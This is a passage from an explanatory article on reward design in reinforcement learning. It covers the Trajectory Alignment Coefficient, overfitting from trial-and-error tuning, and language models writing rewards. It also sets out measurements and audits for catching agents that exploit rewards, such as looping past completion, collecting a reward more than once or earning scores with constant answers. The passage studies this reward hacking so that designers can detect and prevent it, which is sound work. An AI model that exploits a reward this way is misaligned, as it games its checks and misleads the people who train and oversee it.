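
Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the ranking test into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. When there are no ties, it is

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The score is 1 if the reward ranks every pair of runs as the person does and −1 if it ranks every pair the opposite way. The robot's five runs make ten pairs. With the goal 20 steps away, the original reward ranks six pairs correctly and four incorrectly, for a score of 0.2. Rewarding the checkpoint only once raises the score to 0.4, and the revised reward scores 0.8.

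The coefficient weighs all pairs equally, so a designer also needs to check which pairs are in the wrong order. The revised reward scores 0.8 because it reverses the order of circling and idling, which is a harmless error. A reward that reversed only finishing and quitting would also score 0.8, but the robot would quit instead of finishing its job.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world. They chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The participants worked from a ranking of 12 runs, and scores from sets that small closely tracked the score from 1,200 runs. That is encouraging for designers who have to rank runs by hand, but a complex task may need many more runs. The runs also have to be varied. Muslimani and colleagues generated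 theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asking another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns of 15 pairs of runs and which run in each pair an expert preferred, but only six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were too small to estimate the size of the benefit precisely. Setting the weights also remained laborious, as people made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

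### The trouble with trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward this way. A reward tuned like this may suit only the algorithm and settings used to tune it.

To measure the problem, Booth and colleagues used a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function in this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

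Researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents stayed fed. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). One function kept agents fed for an average of about 13,000 of 400,000 training steps at 0.99, and about 94,000 at 0.8. Changing the learning algorithm usually had a similar effect.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the right optimal policy, compared with 47% when they were as far apart as possible. The robot with the distant goal showed the same kind of failure, and a designer can find both by including the longest route in the test.

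The usual mistake was to judge how good each situation is without considering how the points add up over time. One expert gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water forever, collecting 0.3 points on most steps and never eating, even though the order of the values looks sensible. Adding up the points for an imagined run that stays at the water and for one that fetches food could have revealed the mistake.

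Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, a broad definition that can include people whose final choice was the best one for their own algorithm. But anyone who reuses the submitted reward with another algorithm still gets a worse agent than the earlier reward would have produced.

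Examining trained agents is still useful when it reveals a cost or goal the designer forgot. Knox and colleagues recommend changing the main reward only to correct such an omission, and keeping any extra guidance for learning separate. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives measurable outcomes from written objectives and fits the weights to people's preferences, which avoids much of the manual tuning.

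### When a language model writes the reward

Language models now do some of the trial and error in designing rewards. A model writes several reward functions, the software trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most promising one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots. One, CARD, automates the ranking test by checking, before training, whether a new reward ranks earlier successful runs above failed ones. This can avoid spending training time on bad reward functions, though CARD didn't consistently outperform the other methods.

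Two of the researchers then rated videos of the trained robots. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether the learning was at fault, the researchers scripted some movements by hand. A humanoid that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place earned a comparable reward, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward. Its designers could have found the fault with the same scripts before anyone trained on the benchmark.

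Watching videos can also miss problems. One robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had done its task had a correlation with the benchmark of 0.78 for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for care tasks. Contact force is hard to see, so the designer has to record it. *RDA* (2026), another of the automated methods, uses a model to check both the images and the values of each reward component for unintended behaviour, but it will miss the force if neither shows it.

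### What to measure after training

The total reward can't reveal that an agent is exploiting it, because exploitation makes the total rise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends logging every run in full, with each component of the reward and flags for particular behaviours. Researchers can then put new questions to old runs without training again. Four measurements cover most of the failures in agents that have no reason to economise or stop:

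| Measurement | How to take it | What a high value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Actions after completion | Count steps from the moment the task is done | Stopping earns no more than continuing |
| Runs that hit the limit | Count finished and unfinished tasks separately | A loop, a missing exit or too short a limit |
| Premature stops | Use tasks that the agent is known to be able to finish | Costs are too high or stopping pays too much |
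| Costs outside the reward | Record energy, tool calls, force or damage | The reward omits something that matters |

Success rates can't replace these measurements, because they count a long, wasteful success the same as a short one. So do the rewards given only at the end of a task, which *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes for coding agents.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, give a formal check for the first row of the table. Let n be the step where a language-model agent gives its final answer, and let N be the set of steps the agent takes after it. The agent has missed its termination if

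|N| > 0 and continued(n, N)

where |N| is the number of steps in N, and continued(n, N) is true if they include further reasoning or tool calls. A program can count the tool calls directly, while a language model can judge less obvious cases.

The check starts from the agent's final answer. A vacuum cleaner never gives one, so its designer has to choose a starting point based on the state of the world, such as the first step at which every square is clean. For a task the agent can't finish, the check starts at the step where the agent has enough evidence to give up. ImpasseBench marks this step for coding agents.

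Bi and colleagues define premature termination as ending with an output that doesn't meet the task's stated requirements. That definition would also include an agent that honestly reports that a task is impossible, so the designer should apply it only to tasks the agent could have finished. To detect loops, Bi and colleagues compare each group of consecutive steps with the next group of the same length and check whether the second repeats the first without progress.

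Language models are still unreliable at applying such definitions. Bi and colleagues tested their system on 303 runs into which they had inserted faults of ten kinds. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the system found the exact step where the decisive fault occurred in 31% of runs and included the right kind of fault among its suggestions in 46%. When the model judged the whole run at once, those figures were 4% and 18%. It is safer to let ordinary software count whatever it can and to use a model's judgement to choose which runs a person should read.

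*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of 147 training environments. Every one to three days, the developers checked 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs such as more than one final result, or results that the environment accepted after the session ended, either of which could let an agent collect a reward more than once. They also looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer earned that score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the agent's work and checked what it actually did.

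Auditors also need to look at earlier versions of the agent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that auditors who compare only the start and end of training can mistake when a shortcut became obvious for when it first appeared. The successful audits in the paper sampled the whole of training, found an interval in which the behaviour changed, and then narrowed it.

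When a run looks suspicious, Knox and colleagues suggest editing it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and edited runs. If the original has the higher return, the reward function has a loophole. If the edited run does, the problem is probably in the agent's learning, and changing the reward function may not help.

### When to repeat the tests

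A reward function that passes these tests at one time limit may fail them at another. Under the original reward, the robot that circles its checkpoint gains 0.1 points per four-step lap. With a limit of 300 steps, circling scores 7.5 and finishing scores 8, so the reward passes. Circling scores higher than finishing once the limit exceeds 320 steps.

Changing the robot can bring back a loop that the designer had removed. If the checkpoint still gives its reward every time but the designer raises the step penalty to 0.13, each four-step lap loses 0.02 points. A faster robot that needs only three steps per lap gains 0.11. Adding an action can also change the result. If the checkpoint gives its reward only once, the step penalty is back at 0.1, the goal is 150 steps away and the robot has no way to quit, a crash penalty of 5 points is enough to make finishing its best choice. If the designer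 then adds a quit button, the robot presses it immediately. More training or a larger network can also change the robot's behavior, since agents sometimes suddenly begin to exploit a reward as they become more capable.

Repeating the tests is easier if the designer saves them in a form that doesn't depend on the agent. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes every random event in the simulation, so designers can test any policy in exactly the same situation. The tests should also include situations that look easy. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, although a standard measure of difficulty had rated such scenes easy.

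### What imagined runs cannot reveal

A list of imagined runs contains only what somebody thought of, so it could easily have missed the loops that the boat-racing and bicycle-riding agents found. The list also can't be used to predict which of several equally good policies an agent will learn, or whether it will learn a good one.

A bad outcome can become more common during training even if the reward ranks it below success. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward from a model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

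The image model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but most of the failures were runs in which little happened, which are easy to recognise. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, little better than chance. A ranking test therefore needs near misses as well as obvious failures.

Near misses alone don't solve the problem, because training of this kind keeps the new policy close to the old one. In the ideal case, each outcome's new share is proportional to

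old share × e^(score/β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Suppose the robot begins with 17% successes scoring 0.8, 14% wrong-drawer failures scoring 0.7 and 69% other failures scoring 0.2. With β at 0.5, the shares become about 35%, 23% and 42%. The reward ranks all three outcomes correctly, but wrong-drawer failures still become more common, because they replace runs that scored even lower.

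Luo and colleagues therefore recommend using the reward function to score the policy's runs before training. An outcome will tend to become more common if it scores higher than the runs it could replace. On a second task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube, they used this rule to predict which of three cube arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often after training. In the arrangement they picked, the error rate rose from 20% to 69%, and it didn't rise in the other two. The rule predicted correctly in all nine studies where they tried it. It covers only outcomes that the policy already produces before training, so it can't predict a loop that the agent discovers later.
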